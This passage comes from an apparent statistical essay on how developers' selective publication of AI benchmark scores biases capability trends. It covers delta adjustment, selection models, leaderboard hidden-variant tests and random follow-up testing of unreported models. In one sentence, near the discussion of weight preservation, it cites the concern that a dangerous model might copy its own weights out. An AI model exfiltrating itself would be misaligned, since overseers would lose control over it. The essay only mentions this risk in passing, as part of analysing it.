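Perfect coverage of the published scores would not solve the problem of the withheld ones. Suppose that scores vary around the shared pattern with a standard deviation of ten points, and that developers publish only the scores above the pattern. The published scores then average eight points above it, and a predictor trained on them predicts that level. If a researcher hides some of the published scores and predicts them, the median error is about 4.4 points, close to the real result of 4.6. But the withheld scores average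 eight points below the pattern, so the predictions for them are 16 points too high on average.

If developers had published every score in this example, the median error would have been about 6.7 points. Selective publication can therefore make a predictor look more accurate, because the published scores are more alike than the full set. Selection this extreme is unlikely in the real table, but an error of 4.6 points doesn't rule it out.

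Better algorithms don't avoid the problem. Saha, Feitelberg and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model*, note that classical methods for filling in tables assume that values are missing at random (MAR). They trained their own model, MatrixFormer, on more than a million artificial tables, including some in which the hidden values affected which cells were blank. This could help if the scores developers hide follow similar patterns, but nobody knows whether they do. The researchers also tested MatrixFormer on an earlier copy of the BenchPress data, but could again check its predictions only against published scores.

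### What developers leave out of their reports

Zeng and Papailiopoulos give two figures for how much of the record developers control, and the two are hard to reconcile. They write that roughly half the scores come from outside the model's own developer, but in their breakdown of the table, about four in five come from developers' own materials. When sources disagreed, they used the score in the developer's release post rather than the one on an independent leaderboard.

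Developers sometimes report much higher scores than others measure for the same model. In *GardenBench*, Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues (2026) cite a Gemini model for which Google reported 71.8 percent on MMLU while independent researchers measured 65.2. They also argue that developers publish scores on the benchmarks where their models do well and withhold the rest. This claim is plausible, but they support it with references and examples, not with a count of withheld scores.

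The most detailed audit of developers' reports concerns safety tests. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a checklist of what a developer should disclose when it tests whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied it to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of 16 of the 23 criteria, at least one report met the criterion fully or partly. No report met any of the other seven. No report included an example question, full details of how the testers got the best performance out of the model, or a description of what results would have disproved its conclusions.

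Missing details like these can hide progress as well as exaggerate it. OpenAI's report gave o3 and the older o1 the same score, 59 percent, on a virology test in which the model picked one correct answer. SecureBio, which developed the test, later ran both models in its recommended format, where they had to find every correct answer. o3 scored 44 percent and o1 scored 35 percent. Although OpenAI published both of its scores, a trend based on them would have shown no improvement.

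The audit can't show how many results the three companies withheld, because Reed and colleagues examined the tests that appeared in the reports, and the checklist has no item for tests that a developer ran but left out. They also chose companies that were among the most open, so other developers' reports are probably less complete.

A developer may prefer a low score to a high one on tests of dangerous abilities. McCaslin and colleagues give the example of publishing results only for a model with its safeguards on, which makes the model look less dangerous than it would be if someone bypassed them. The missing result is then the higher one, and delta is negative.

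### METR's time horizons

METR runs its own tests, so a developer can't keep a released model's poor results out of METR's data. METR estimates how long each task takes a human expert, gives the tasks to a model, and fits a curve that relates this time to the model's chance of success. The model's time horizon is the task length, in human expert time, at which that chance is 50%.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* covers public frontier models, and METR warns that it may skip some releases because its capacity is limited. The data are therefore better for estimating the trend among frontier models than the average trend across all models. They also omit abandoned models.

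Some of METR's other choices affect the trend more than a few skipped models would. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), a January update, METR shortened its estimated doubling time for models released since 2023 by a fifth, from 165 days to 131. The change came from revised measurements, not new disclosures by developers. In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), METR explains that with the roughly 230 tasks it then used, a typical horizon was uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. A different but reasonable curve would have lowered recent models' horizons by up to 35 percent. METR also noted in the January update that relatively few of its tasks were still too hard for the newest models.

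Because developers don't filter METR's results, the time horizons could help to reveal a growing bias in a capability index. If developers were becoming more selective, index scores would rise faster than the same models' time horizons would justify. Ho and colleagues found a close relationship between the two measures:

time horizon = exp(3.69 × C_m − 4.58)

The equation accounted for 85 percent of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. By this equation, the 0.12-unit gap between reported and unreported benchmarks corresponds to a 56 percent longer time horizon.

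However, this comparison wasn't designed to find a growing bias. Ho and colleagues fitted the conversion to a random 60 percent of the models and checked it on the other 40 percent, so both groups could contain old and new models. The conversion turns 0.55 units a year into a doubling time of about four months, which is close to METR's January figure. But this isn't independent evidence, because they fitted the conversion to METR's results. If the index overstated every year's progress by a tenth, the fitted value of 3.69 would be about a tenth too low and the doubling time would be the same. Fitting the conversion to older models and checking it on newer ones would be a better test.

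## Imputation when a result's absence depends on its value

If developers hold back results because the results are poor, an analyst can model that behaviour in two main ways. A selection model describes how the chance of reporting depends on the score, and a pattern-mixture model describes how the unreported scores differ from the reported ones. Both give a corrected trend, but each relies on an assumption that the analyst cannot test with the published scores.

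The same invented example applies to both. In year 1, developers train ten models and report scores for eight of them, with a mean of 50. In year 2, they train ten more and report scores for five, with a mean of 62. The published average rises by 12 points, while the share of models with reported scores falls from 0.8 to 0.5. The example assumes the analyst knows that all 20 models exist, although outsiders don't know this about abandoned models.

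### Impute first, then shift

The simplest pattern-mixture method is delta adjustment. *Sensitivity analysis method in the presence of a missing not at random* (2025) describes it in three steps:

1. Fill the gaps by multiple imputation, as if the scores were missing at random (MAR).
2. Change the imputed values to reflect a suspicion about the missing ones, for example by subtracting ten points from each.
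3. Analyse each completed dataset and pool the results with Rubin's rules.

In the invented record, the analyst knows nothing about a model except its year, so the first step draws the missing scores around that year's reported mean. Subtracting delta from each draw then makes the unreported models worse by delta on average. If r is the reported share and M the reported mean, the mean of all the models is

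full mean = r × M + (1 − r) × (M − delta) = M − (1 − r) × delta

For year 1 this is 50 − 0.2 × delta, and for year 2 it is 62 − 0.5 × delta. The slope is the difference between them:

slope = 12 − 0.3 × delta

| Delta | Mean of unreported models, year 1 | Mean of unreported models, year 2 | Mean of all models, year 1 | Mean of all models, year 2 | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 60 | 72 | 52 | 67 | 15 |
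| 0 | 50 | 62 | 50 | 62 | 12 |
| 10 | 40 | 52 | 48 | 57 | 9 |
| 20 | 30 | 42 | 46 | 52 | 6 |
| 40 | 10 | 22 | 42 | 42 | 0 |

White (2011) recommends this kind of analysis for clinical trials, expressing the untestable assumption as a value of delta and varying delta over a plausible range. The bottom row is often the most useful because it shows how bad the missing results would have to be to cancel the finding. Here progress disappears only if the two unreported models of year 1 averaged 10 points while their published rivals averaged 50. Someone who knows the field may find that absurd, but could not conclude so from the table alone.

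The slope depends on delta only because the reported share changed. If developers had reported half their models in both years, a delta of 10 would lower both means by five points, and the slope would still be 12. If delta itself changes, the formula becomes

slope = 12 + 0.2 × delta₁ − 0.5 × delta₂

where delta₁ and delta₂ are the gaps in the two years. Suppose developers become more selective about quality as well as reporting less, and delta goes from 10 to 20. The slope is then 4, lower than with a constant delta of either 10 or 20. An analyst who tries only constant values would miss this.

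When there are other data on the unreported models, the analyst should subtract only part of delta in the second step. Suppose some public models lack a score on a new benchmark, and their scores on older benchmarks suggest they would do five points worse on it than the models with scores. MAR imputation already includes this five-point gap. Subtracting another ten would make the total gap 15, so an analyst who believes delta is ten should subtract only five.

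Shifting by a fixed number of points can also push a score below 0 or above 100. Shifting the log odds of success, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the score as a fraction, keeps every score in range. Lowering the log odds by 1 turns an imputed score of 50 into 27 and one of 62 into 38. *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification of Breast-Cancer Pathology AI Agreement* (2026) applies shifts from −2 to +2 to missing labels from human readers. Its estimates moved by less than 0.4 of a percentage point under both reported models. A sensitivity analysis can therefore be reassuring, although this one doesn't identify why the labels were missing. Schuckers and colleagues made a similar adjustment when they put a ceiling on imputed hockey scores, which made the missing values worse than they would be under MAR.

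Delta also affects the frontier trend, by changing the chance that a hidden model beat the best published score. Suppose that score is 75 in year 2, and the five unreported scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. The chance that at least one hidden model beat 75 is about 5 percent with a delta of 10, 40 percent with a delta of zero, and 91 percent with a delta of −10. An analyst who is sure that hidden models are much worse can mostly ignore them when estimating the frontier.

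### Let the chance of reporting depend on the score

A selection model starts from developers' decisions. The usual form is

logit P(report) = a + b × score

where logit P is the log odds, ln(P / (1 − P)). If b is zero, the score has no effect on reporting. If b is 0.1, each extra ten points multiplies the odds of reporting by e, or about 2.7. A negative b would mean that developers are more likely to hold back their stronger models.

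Fitting the model and imputing from it takes four steps:

1. Choose a shape for the distribution of all scores, reported or not, such as a bell curve.
2. Choose a formula for the chance of reporting, such as the one above.
3. Find the mean, spread, a and b that make the published scores and the number of unreported models most probable.
4. Draw each missing score from the distribution of all scores, weighted by the chance that a developer would have withheld a score that low or that high.

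Diggle and Kenward's dropout model has this structure, with an earlier measurement added. Molenberghs and Verbeke (2006), in *The Diggle-Kenward model for dropout*, give a version that translates easily to benchmarks:

logit P(missing) = ψ₀ + ψ₁ × new score + ψ₂ × old score

If ψ₁ is zero, whether the new score is missing depends only on the old score, which is observed, so the new score is missing at random. If the old score's coefficient is also zero, the new score is missing completely at random (MCAR). Whether the missing-at-random assumption holds therefore depends on ψ₁, but ψ₁ multiplies the new score, which is unknown for the unreported results. Molenberghs and Verbeke add that the likelihood tends to be rather flat, so very different parameter values explain the data almost equally well.

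Selection and pattern-mixture models can be two descriptions of the same thing. Suppose the reported and unreported scores each follow a bell curve with the same standard deviation σ, and the curves are delta apart. Dividing one curve by the other gives the odds of reporting at each score, and these odds have exactly the logistic form above, with

b = delta / σ²

With σ at 10 and delta at 10, b is 0.1 in both years. The value of a must fall from year 1 to year 2 because the reported share falls. A developer had a 50 percent chance of reporting a model that scored 31 in year 1 or 57 in year 2. A model scoring 40 would have had a 71 percent chance of being reported in year 1 and 15 percent in year 2.

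This translation makes a delta easier to judge. Few people have a sense of the average gap between reported and unreported models, but someone who follows AI companies may well have a view on whether their publishing standards rose by 26 points in a year when the average model improved by nine.

Another option is a shared-parameter model, which connects scores and dropout through hidden traits that affect both, as the joint model of basketball careers did. For AI, the trait might be a model's general strength, estimated from its available scores. That could help with public models that lack some scores, but the analyst can't estimate the trait for an abandoned model with no scores.

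### Every delta fits the published scores equally well

The pattern-mixture model fits the data equally well at every value of delta, so comparing fits cannot show which value is right. The model has one part for how many developers report, one for the reported scores and one for the unreported scores, and delta appears only in the last. Nobody observed the unreported scores, so the likelihood sums the probabilities of all the values they could have taken, and that sum is 1 for any delta. In the table above, all five rows reproduce the same observed data, eight reports averaging 50 and five averaging 62.

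Fitting a selection model does produce an estimate of b, but that estimate comes from the shape assumed for the distribution of scores in the first step. If all scores follow a bell curve and developers withhold the weak ones, the published scores should have a shortened lower tail. The more lopsided the published scores are in this way, the larger the estimate of b.

Suppose that the published scores form a perfectly symmetrical bell curve. An analyst who assumes that all the scores, reported and unreported, form a single bell curve finds no sign of withholding, sets b to zero and reports a slope of 12. Another analyst assumes that the reported and unreported scores form two separate bell curves. The published scores would then be symmetrical whatever the value of delta, so they provide no evidence about it, and the slope could be 12, 6 or 0. The analysts have the same data and differ only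 in their assumptions about how the scores are distributed, which they cannot check without the unreported scores.

The problem extends beyond normal distributions, because Molenberghs and colleagues proved in 2008 that every MNAR model has exactly one MAR counterpart that fits the observed data equally well. In the invented record, the counterpart of the model with a delta of 20 is the model with a delta of zero. The two predict different average scores for the unreported AI models of year 2, 42 and 62, and only the unreported scores could show which is closer.

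Molenberghs and colleagues allow that an analyst with good reason to believe in a particular family of models can make progress within that family. Someone might reject the counterpart as contrived because it usually has no conventional form, but any reason for preferring one family has to be based on something other than its fit to the data.

### Two cows out of 107

One of Diggle and Kenward's own examples shows how fragile such evidence can be. They had first-year milk yields for all 107 cows, but 27 cows had no usable second-year yield because they had developed mastitis, an infection of the udder. The selection model gave strong evidence that these yields were missing not at random.

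Kenward reanalyzed the data in 1998 and, as Molenberghs and Verbeke recount, found that the evidence disappeared when he removed two unusual cows. It also disappeared when he kept all 107 cows but modeled second-year yields, given first-year yields, with a *t*-distribution instead of a normal distribution. The *t*-distribution has heavier tails, which make extreme values more probable.

Jansen, Hens and colleagues (2006) point out in *The nature of sensitivity in monotone missing not at random models* that a later analysis identified the same two cows and a third as influential, and that all three had complete data. They stood out because of an extreme rise in yield from one year to the next. The model has to infer the missing yields from the assumed shape of the distribution, so a few unusual values among the cows that stayed can look like a pattern in the cows that dropped out. Jansen and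 colleagues also warn that this kind of analysis can miss subjects whose data really are missing not at random.

The significance tests were also unreliable. Hens, Aerts and colleagues compare two standard tests of MAR on the cow data in *The Behavior of the Likelihood Ratio Test For Testing Missingness*. One gave a p-value of 0.02 and the other 0.002, although both test the same hypothesis and should agree in large samples. Both rely on a reference distribution that holds only under certain regularity conditions, which selection models can violate. Later work has made the models more robust. *Robust estimation of dropout models using hierarchical likelihood* applies one such method to the same herd, but describes it as reducing the effect of wrong assumptions without eliminating it.

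Benchmark records have many potential outliers. One model trained on the test questions, or one score obtained with an unusually generous setup, could stretch the upper tail of a year's results. A selection model might then attribute the skew to weak AI models that developers had hidden.

### A selection model for published benchmark tables

At least one researcher has fitted an MNAR model to real AI evaluation records. In *Heckman-Corrected Epistemic Uncertainty*, Howe (2026) used the last public copy of the results tables from Papers with Code, a site that collected scores from machine learning papers until it closed in 2025. The tables have many gaps because authors usually test a method on only some of the standard datasets.

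Howe fitted the model that the economist James Heckman introduced in the 1970s, which has one equation for the score and one for whether it gets reported. Each equation has an error term for whatever the known facts don't explain, and ρ is the correlation between the two. If ρ is positive, results that are better than expected are more likely to appear. The average published score is then

expected score + ρ × σ × λ

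where σ is the standard deviation of the unexplained part of the scores, and λ grows as the chance of reporting falls. For reported shares of 0.8 and 0.5, λ is 0.35 and 0.80. If σ is 10, the corrected slope in the invented record is therefore about 12 − 4.5ρ.

For each kind of task, Howe took the eight most-reported datasets and predicted scores from a method's results on the others. In 8 of the 13 fits, the estimate of ρ was at the limit of its range, +1 or −1, a common sign that the data don't contain enough information to estimate the model. Among the other five, an image-recognition fit gave 0.87 and a machine-translation fit gave −0.90. In the invented record, these values would mean slopes of about 8 and 16, compared with 12 uncorrected. Howe presents the exercise as a warning about the method, not as an estimate of reporting bias.

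The Papers with Code analysis had no instrument, which is a variable that affects whether a result appears but not the result itself. Heckman's model works best with one. In a simulation in the same paper, Howe set the true ρ to 0.9. With an instrument, the model's average error in the under-sampled region was close to zero. Without one, the errors were larger than the noise in a single observation, and the estimate of ρ fell to 0.14. One version without an instrument still had intervals that contained the truth 85 percent of the time, against a target of 90 percent, but only because the intervals were so wide.

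Most other work on language model records does not model the missing scores. Lin and Lin (2026), in *Balance of Benchmarks*, collected 5,371 developer-reported scores for 354 model configurations on 148 benchmarks, which cover about a tenth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. All their analyses are conditional on a score having been reported. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025) checks for publication bias, but only for the tendency of noisy results to look large and attract attention. Correcting for that left its main conclusions unchanged. The correction does not cover designs that nobody trained or reported, which the paper calls "inherently unobservable".

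### Can prediction tests pick the right method?

A researcher can't use fit to the published data to choose between deltas, but might instead delete some known values, impute them by several methods and keep the method that predicts them best. *Imputation of Public Opinion Data with Large Language Models* (Holtdirk, Ahnert and colleagues, 2026) tested whether methods that predict well also lead to good statistical conclusions, using real surveys, mainly from the Pew Research Center in the United States.

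For each of 140 opinion questions, the researchers sampled 500 people who had answered it and deleted half the answers. Under MCAR the deletions were random. Under MAR they depended on a person's political ideology, which stayed in the data, and under MNAR they depended on the deleted answer itself. The researchers then imputed the deleted answers with language models and with standard statistical methods, estimated the relationship between opinion and ideology, and compared it with the relationship in the complete data.

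Under MAR, methods that predicted well also tended to estimate the relationship well. Across ten methods, the ranking by estimation error correlated at 0.90 with the ranking by how closely the imputed answers matched the true distribution, and at 0.83 with the ranking by accuracy on individual answers. Under MNAR, these correlations fell to 0.08 and 0.01, so choosing a method by its predictions would have been little better than choosing at random.

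Holtdirk and colleagues explain that every method that learns from the observed answers reproduces their distorted distribution. A language model given none of those answers came closest to the true distribution when answers were missing not at random (MNAR), but its intervals were among the least reliable. This is presumably because it estimated the overall mix of answers fairly accurately but misjudged how answers related to ideology.

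A conventional form of multiple imputation, which fills each gap with the answer of a similar respondent, produced 95 percent intervals that contained the true value 95 percent of the time under MAR and 88 percent under MNAR. That drop is fairly mild, even though the researchers deliberately picked questions on which MNAR gaps did the most damage. But missing answers can distort a relationship between two variables less than they distort an average. If answers go missing because of their own values, and ideology depends linearly on those answers, the remaining respondents still lie around the same line. Removing low scores, however, directly raises an average. The results may therefore understate the risk to an average capability trend.

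Unlike anyone working with AI records, Holtdirk and colleagues could also score the predictions against the missing values, because they had deleted those answers themselves.

### How far could the missing scores move the trend?

An analyst who wants to assume nothing about the missing scores can bound the trend by setting them to their lowest and highest possible values. If the benchmark runs from 0 to 100, the mean across all models is between 40 and 60 in year 1, when two models are unreported, and between 31 and 81 in year 2, when five are. The slope is therefore at least 31 − 60 = −29 and at most 81 − 40 = 41.

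These limits are certain but not much use. To reach −29, both hidden models of year 1 must have had perfect scores and all five of year 2 must have scored zero. Milder assumptions narrow the range:

| Assumption about the unreported models | Possible slopes |
|---|---|
| None, beyond scores of 0 to 100 | −29 to 41 |
| No better on average than the reported ones in either year | −19 to 22 |
| The same delta in both years | −3 to 23.4 |

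None of these assumptions is enough to show even whether models improved. The second is doubtful for AI because developers sometimes hold a model back for being too capable, although it would be natural for ageing athletes.

The range is wide because so many results are missing. Its width is 100 points multiplied by the sum of the two unreported shares, here 0.2 + 0.5, which gives 70 points. If developers had reported 98 percent of their models in both years, the range would be only four points wide, and the worst-case range would be a good way to report the result.

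*Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) compares how well language models predict individual people's answers when given different information about them. Models sometimes gave no valid answer, so the paper recalculated every comparison, allowing each missing answer to be anything from perfect to completely wrong. Of the 117 differences that had been statistically clear, 102 remained so.

*MIRROR* (2026), a benchmark of how well language models judge their own abilities, lost 28 percent of the results in one experiment to technical failures. In the completed results, a measure of failure in the models' weak areas fell by 72.9 percent between two test conditions. Reweighting those results to resemble the missing ones gave the same figure, and counting every missing result as wrong gave a fall of 55.5 percent. A moderate allowance for MNAR, well short of the worst case, gave a range of 12.3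 to 77.8 percent. The agreement between the first two figures is weak evidence that the missing results did not bias the estimate, because reweighting corrects only for differences that the researchers recorded.

### Adding doubt about delta to the interval

The standard error that Rubin's rules give for a delta-adjusted estimate leaves out uncertainty about delta, though readers can easily mistake it for the total uncertainty. Changing delta from 0 to 40 lowers the slope in every completed dataset by exactly 12 points. The slopes therefore vary across datasets no more than before, and B, the part of the variance meant to reflect the missing data, stays the same.

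The analyst can include that doubt by giving delta a prior, a probability distribution that expresses what someone believes before seeing the data. The analyst then draws a separate random value of delta for each completed dataset, so the variance computed with Rubin's rules includes the extra variation. White (2004) proposed a Bayesian model of this kind for clinical trials, with priors based on experts' opinions.

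In the invented record, suppose the prior for delta has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 10. The central estimate of the slope is 9. Because delta enters the slope multiplied by 0.3, doubt about it contributes a standard deviation of 3 points. This combines with the ordinary sampling error by adding the squares. If reported scores within a year have a standard deviation of 10, and the analyst treats the reported shares as known, the effect depends on the size of the record:

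| Models trained each year | Standard error of the slope with delta fixed at 10 | With the prior for delta |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.7 | 6.4 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 3.5 |

With only 13 published scores, most of the uncertainty is sampling error, and the prior on delta hardly matters. With ten times as many models and the same reported shares, sampling error falls by more than two-thirds, but the 3 points of uncertainty from delta remain. The 95 percent interval then runs from about 5.5 to 12.5 points a year with delta fixed, and from 2 to 16 with the prior. Analysing a large record at a single delta can therefore make the estimate look far more precise than it is.

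This prior also assumes that delta is the same in both years. If an analyst instead gives each year's delta an independent prior with a standard deviation of 10, the contribution to the slope rises from 3 points to 5.4. Independent priors are probably closer to the truth for AI, given how quickly developers' reasons for holding models back have changed.

In most Bayesian analyses the choice of prior matters less as data accumulate, but under the pattern-mixture model even a thousand published scores leave beliefs about delta unchanged. Two analysts who start with different priors for delta will therefore keep disagreeing about the trend until they learn something about the results that developers did not publish.

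## Outside information that could fix the assumptions

Three facts could help settle a disagreement about delta: how many results developers left out, what those results were, and what rule developers used to choose which to omit. A complete list of trained models would show how many results are missing. Testing some of the unreported models would show what their results were, and repeating published tests can reveal part of the rule. Without any of this information, an analyst can still ask how much hidden testing there could be before a published result no longer held.

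### How many hidden variants can a lead survive?

Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, consider a developer that privately tests k variants of a model, submits the one with the highest score, and ranks just above a competitor. They ask how large k would have to be for luck to plausibly explain the lead, without trying to estimate k itself.

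The answer depends on how alike the variants are. On a benchmark with fixed questions, a score is partly luck because a different set of questions would have given a different score. Similar variants tend to get the same questions right, so they share much of their luck. If 27 equally good variants had independent luck, the highest score would be about 2.0 standard errors too high on average. If their scores had a correlation of 0.56, the excess would be only 1.3 standard errors. Identical variants would all get the same score, so the developer would gain nothing by testing more of them.

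Yang and Chen start from the assumption that no variant is truly better than the competitor. Under that assumption, a large lead is most likely when every variant is exactly as good as the competitor. If each score has a standard error of 1, the chance that the best variant's lead M exceeds some size m is then

P(M > m) = average over G of [1 − Φ((m − G) / √(1 − ρ_w))^k]

Here ρ_w is the correlation between two variants' scores, and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. G is the luck that all k leads share, partly because the variants are alike and partly because every lead subtracts the same competitor's score. It has mean zero and variance 1 + ρ_w − 2ρ_b, where ρ_b is the correlation between a variant's score and the competitor's.

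For a given G, the Φ term is the chance that one variant's lead stays below m. Its kth power is the chance that all k leads stay below m. Subtracting this from 1 gives the chance that at least one exceeds m. Averaging over G then accounts for the shared luck.

A lead has statistical support at a given k if this probability is 5 percent or less. The sensitivity curve shows the largest k at which a lead still has support, for each assumed correlation between the variants. The table gives the lead needed to keep that support with 27 variants when ρ_b is 0.5. Singh and colleagues counted 27 variants for Meta.

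| Lowest correlation between any two variants | Lead needed, in standard errors of the lead | Number of independent variants with the same effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | 2.77 | 18.5 |
| 0.56 | 2.68 | 14.0 |
| 0.71 | 2.54 | 9.2 |
| 0.86 | 2.31 | 4.8 |

A developer that tested only one model would need a lead of 1.64. The curve uses the lowest correlation in the family because an average can hide a variant that differs from the rest. If a family has twenty near-copies and one very different model, its average correlation is high, but the different model still gives the developer another chance at a lucky score.

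Nobody outside the company can measure the correlation between hidden variants, and even for public models the estimate depends on how it is calculated. Yang and Chen trained five versions of a small open model and tested them on 14,042 general-knowledge questions from MMLU and 1,319 mathematics problems from GSM8K. With all the questions pooled, the typical correlation between two versions was 0.89. But a leaderboard that averages the two benchmark scores weights them equally, so the smaller benchmark contributes about 91 percent of the random variation in the average. The versions agreed much less on the mathematics problems, so the correlation between their average scores was only 0.46.

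That figure comes from treating each question as a separate draw. When Yang and Chen resampled whole MMLU subjects, such as law or chemistry, the correlation rose to 0.92. An analyst therefore has to decide whether random variation across questions or across subjects matters before using the curve.

On Chatbot Arena, the chance errors in the variants' scores are almost uncorrelated, because each variant plays its own battles. Yang and Chen estimated correlations between −0.05 and −0.02 for five pairs of models from the same developer. Hidden variants therefore weaken the evidence for a claimed lead more on Chatbot Arena than on a benchmark where every model answers the same questions.

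### 394 leads on the Open LLM Leaderboard

Yang and Chen applied the method to results on individual questions from the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. They examined 394 claims that a model beats a closely ranked one from another developer. Of these, 391 lacked statistical support even before any correction for hidden variants. The median lead was 0.17 standard errors, about a tenth of the lead needed to support a single comparison with no hidden variants.

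Only the top three claims passed the uncorrected test. The third, with a lead of 1.81, loses support if the developer tested as few as three variants. The second has a lead of 3.26, but that model's scores are so strongly correlated with its competitor's that the formula doesn't apply if the hidden variants' correlation could be as low as 0.56. The Bonferroni correction, which is cruder but assumes nothing about correlation, does support the second claim.

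The first claim, with a lead of 2.61, depends on the assumptions. It holds with 13 variants if their lowest correlation is 0.42, and with 17 if it is 0.56. With 27, the lowest correlation must be at least 0.689. This calculation treats the standard error and the correlation with the competitor as known, but both are estimated from a model that the developer may have chosen because of a lucky score. When Yang and Chen allow for that, the required correlation rises to 0.849.

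In all 12 families of public models measured on the leaderboard's own average score, the lowest correlation within the family was at most 0.792. Models in a hidden family could be more alike, so this doesn't refute the claim, but it does make it look hard for a lead to survive 27 variants. On a later version of the leaderboard, a lead of 3.01 survived 27 variants after every adjustment in the main audit.

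The method assumes that the developer fixed its set of candidates before seeing any scores. Developers probably often test a variant, study its mistakes and train another in response, and the guarantee doesn't cover that. Even a lead that remains after the correction shows only that at least one of the developer's variants is truly better than the competitor, and that variant may not be the one it submitted.

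The audit also concerns leads between models rather than trends over time. Models released a year apart usually differ in score by far more than neighbours on a leaderboard do, so the gap between them would remain even if many more variants were hidden. But that would show only that models had improved, not how fast.

### Testing a random few of the unreported models

Survey researchers have long been able to learn about people who don't reply by following up with a random sample of them. Hansen and Hurwitz (2004) recommend this method in *The Problem of Nonresponse in Sample Surveys*, a reprinted excerpt from their 1946 article. Thompson, Kaputa and Bechtel (2018) explain the procedure in *Strategies for subsampling nonrespondents for economic programs*. Researchers first mail a cheap questionnaire to everyone in the sample, then pay for personal interviews with a random selection of those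 who didn't answer. The survey organisation NORC gives the American Community Survey as a large example, in which the US Census Bureau tries post and telephone before selecting a subsample of the remaining households.

For AI, the second stage would mean testing a small random sample of the unreported models. The gap between their average and the published average is a direct estimate of delta.

Suppose the invented record from the previous section keeps its published slope of 12 points, but developers train 100 models each year. They report 80 of them in year 1 and 50 in year 2. An outside tester then draws five of the 20 unreported models from year 1 and ten of the 50 unreported models from year 2.

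| | Reported mean | Mean of the tested sample | Estimated delta | Estimated mean of all models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 50 | 42 | 8 | 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 42 = 48.4 |
| Year 2 | 62 | 46 | 16 | 0.5 × 62 + 0.5 × 46 = 54.0 |

The corrected slope is 5.6 points, less than half the published one. If scores in each group have a standard deviation of 10, the slope's standard error is about 2.1, and the 95 percent interval runs from roughly 1.4 to 9.8. Testing all 70 unreported models would cut the standard error only to 1.4. Fifteen tests are therefore enough to show that the published slope is too steep, with no need to agree on a prior for delta.

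The second stage adds some random error. Thompson and colleagues warn that in surveys this error can cancel the whole benefit of reducing the bias. In the invented record, the published slope has a standard error of 1.8, slightly less than the corrected slope's. If delta had really been 1 in both years, which an analyst could hardly know beforehand, the published slope would have been only 0.3 points too high, and the follow-up would have made the estimate a little worse.

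The models have to be selected at random. Thompson and colleagues describe how analysts following up on missing replies may start with "quick wins", cases they expect to resemble the people who have already answered. Developers allowed to choose which ten models to disclose might similarly pick those with the best results. The average of those ten would be a poor guide to the other 40.

Follow-up sampling also requires a list of the missing results to draw from at random. It supplies the values of those results but doesn't show how many there are. For private variants and abandoned models, the developer would have to provide the list.

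Some of the sampled models may be untestable. If three of the ten from year 2 no longer exist, the tester can assume that they resemble the other seven, but this is the missing-at-random (MAR) assumption again, applied to fewer models. The three stand for only about 15 of the year's 100 models. Without the assumption, those 15 could have any score from 0 to 100, which would leave the year's average uncertain by 15 points, compared with 50 before the follow-up, apart from sampling error.

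The method works better for the average trend than for the frontier trend, because a random sample of ten from 50 hidden models has only a one-in-five chance of including the best one. To correct the frontier trend, it would be more useful to ask each developer for its highest unreported score and check that score.

### Which models could still be tested?

Testing a model later requires its weights, the numbers that training produced. According to *Where do old AI models go when they die?* (Caswell, 2026), developers almost never delete a model completely when they retire it, and at least one company keeps its old models in cold storage. But unless developers promise to keep old models, they could still delete them.

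Anthropic made such a promise in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025). It committed to preserving the weights of all publicly released models, and of models "deployed for significant internal use" from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* (2025) that this went beyond anything he had seen at other AI labs. Claude Opus 3, retired in January 2026, was the first Anthropic model to go through the full retirement process, according to the company's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*.

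| Kind of model | Covered by Anthropic's promise? |
|---|---|
| Retired after public release | Yes |
| Kept for significant internal use | Yes |
| Private variant that lost to another variant | Not mentioned |
| Abandoned before release or significant internal use | Not mentioned |

The promise therefore helps most with retired models, which already have old scores, and least with models for which outsiders have no scores. It does cover strong models that a company uses internally, which matter for the frontier. But keeping the weights doesn't oblige Anthropic to let anyone test them. The company says the cost of keeping models publicly available rises roughly in line with their number. Running an old model for a few days of tests should cost much less than serving it to customers indefinitely, although testers would also need software that can still run it.

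The essay *On model weight preservation* argues that it could be reckless to keep the weights of a model with severely dangerous abilities, such as helping to build biological weapons, because somebody might steal them or the AI itself might copy them out. If developers did delete such models, the models that could no longer be tested would tend to be the most capable, and a follow-up sample would make the hidden models look weaker than they were. Developers could avoid this by recording a standard set of scores before deletion.

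An estimate of delta from one period may also be wrong for the next. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in November 2026 that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Models held back for that reason could well be stronger than the public ones. If a sample of 2024 models gave a delta of 10, applying it to 2027 might move the average in the wrong direction.

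### Learning the publication rule from replications

Economists face a similar problem with published research, because journals and researchers favour striking results and unpublished studies are hard to find. Andrews and Kasy (2019), in *Identification of and Correction for Publication Bias*, showed that repeating published studies can reveal how strongly publication depended on the result.

Their argument rests on symmetry. Suppose researchers run the same experiment twice, with equal sample sizes. Before anyone selects what to publish, a high result followed by a low one is exactly as likely as a low result followed by a high one. If publication depends only on the first result, any imbalance among the published studies must come from selection. Let f(b, a) be how often a published result of b has a replication result of a, and let p be the chance of publication. Then

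p(b) / p(a) = f(b, a) / f(a, b)

For example, in 100 pairs of experiments where only one result is statistically significant, that result comes first in about 50. If every significant first result is published but only a tenth of the others are, readers will find 50 published studies whose significant result disappeared on replication and five whose result was significant only on replication. The ratio of 50 to 5 shows that significant results were ten times as likely to be published.

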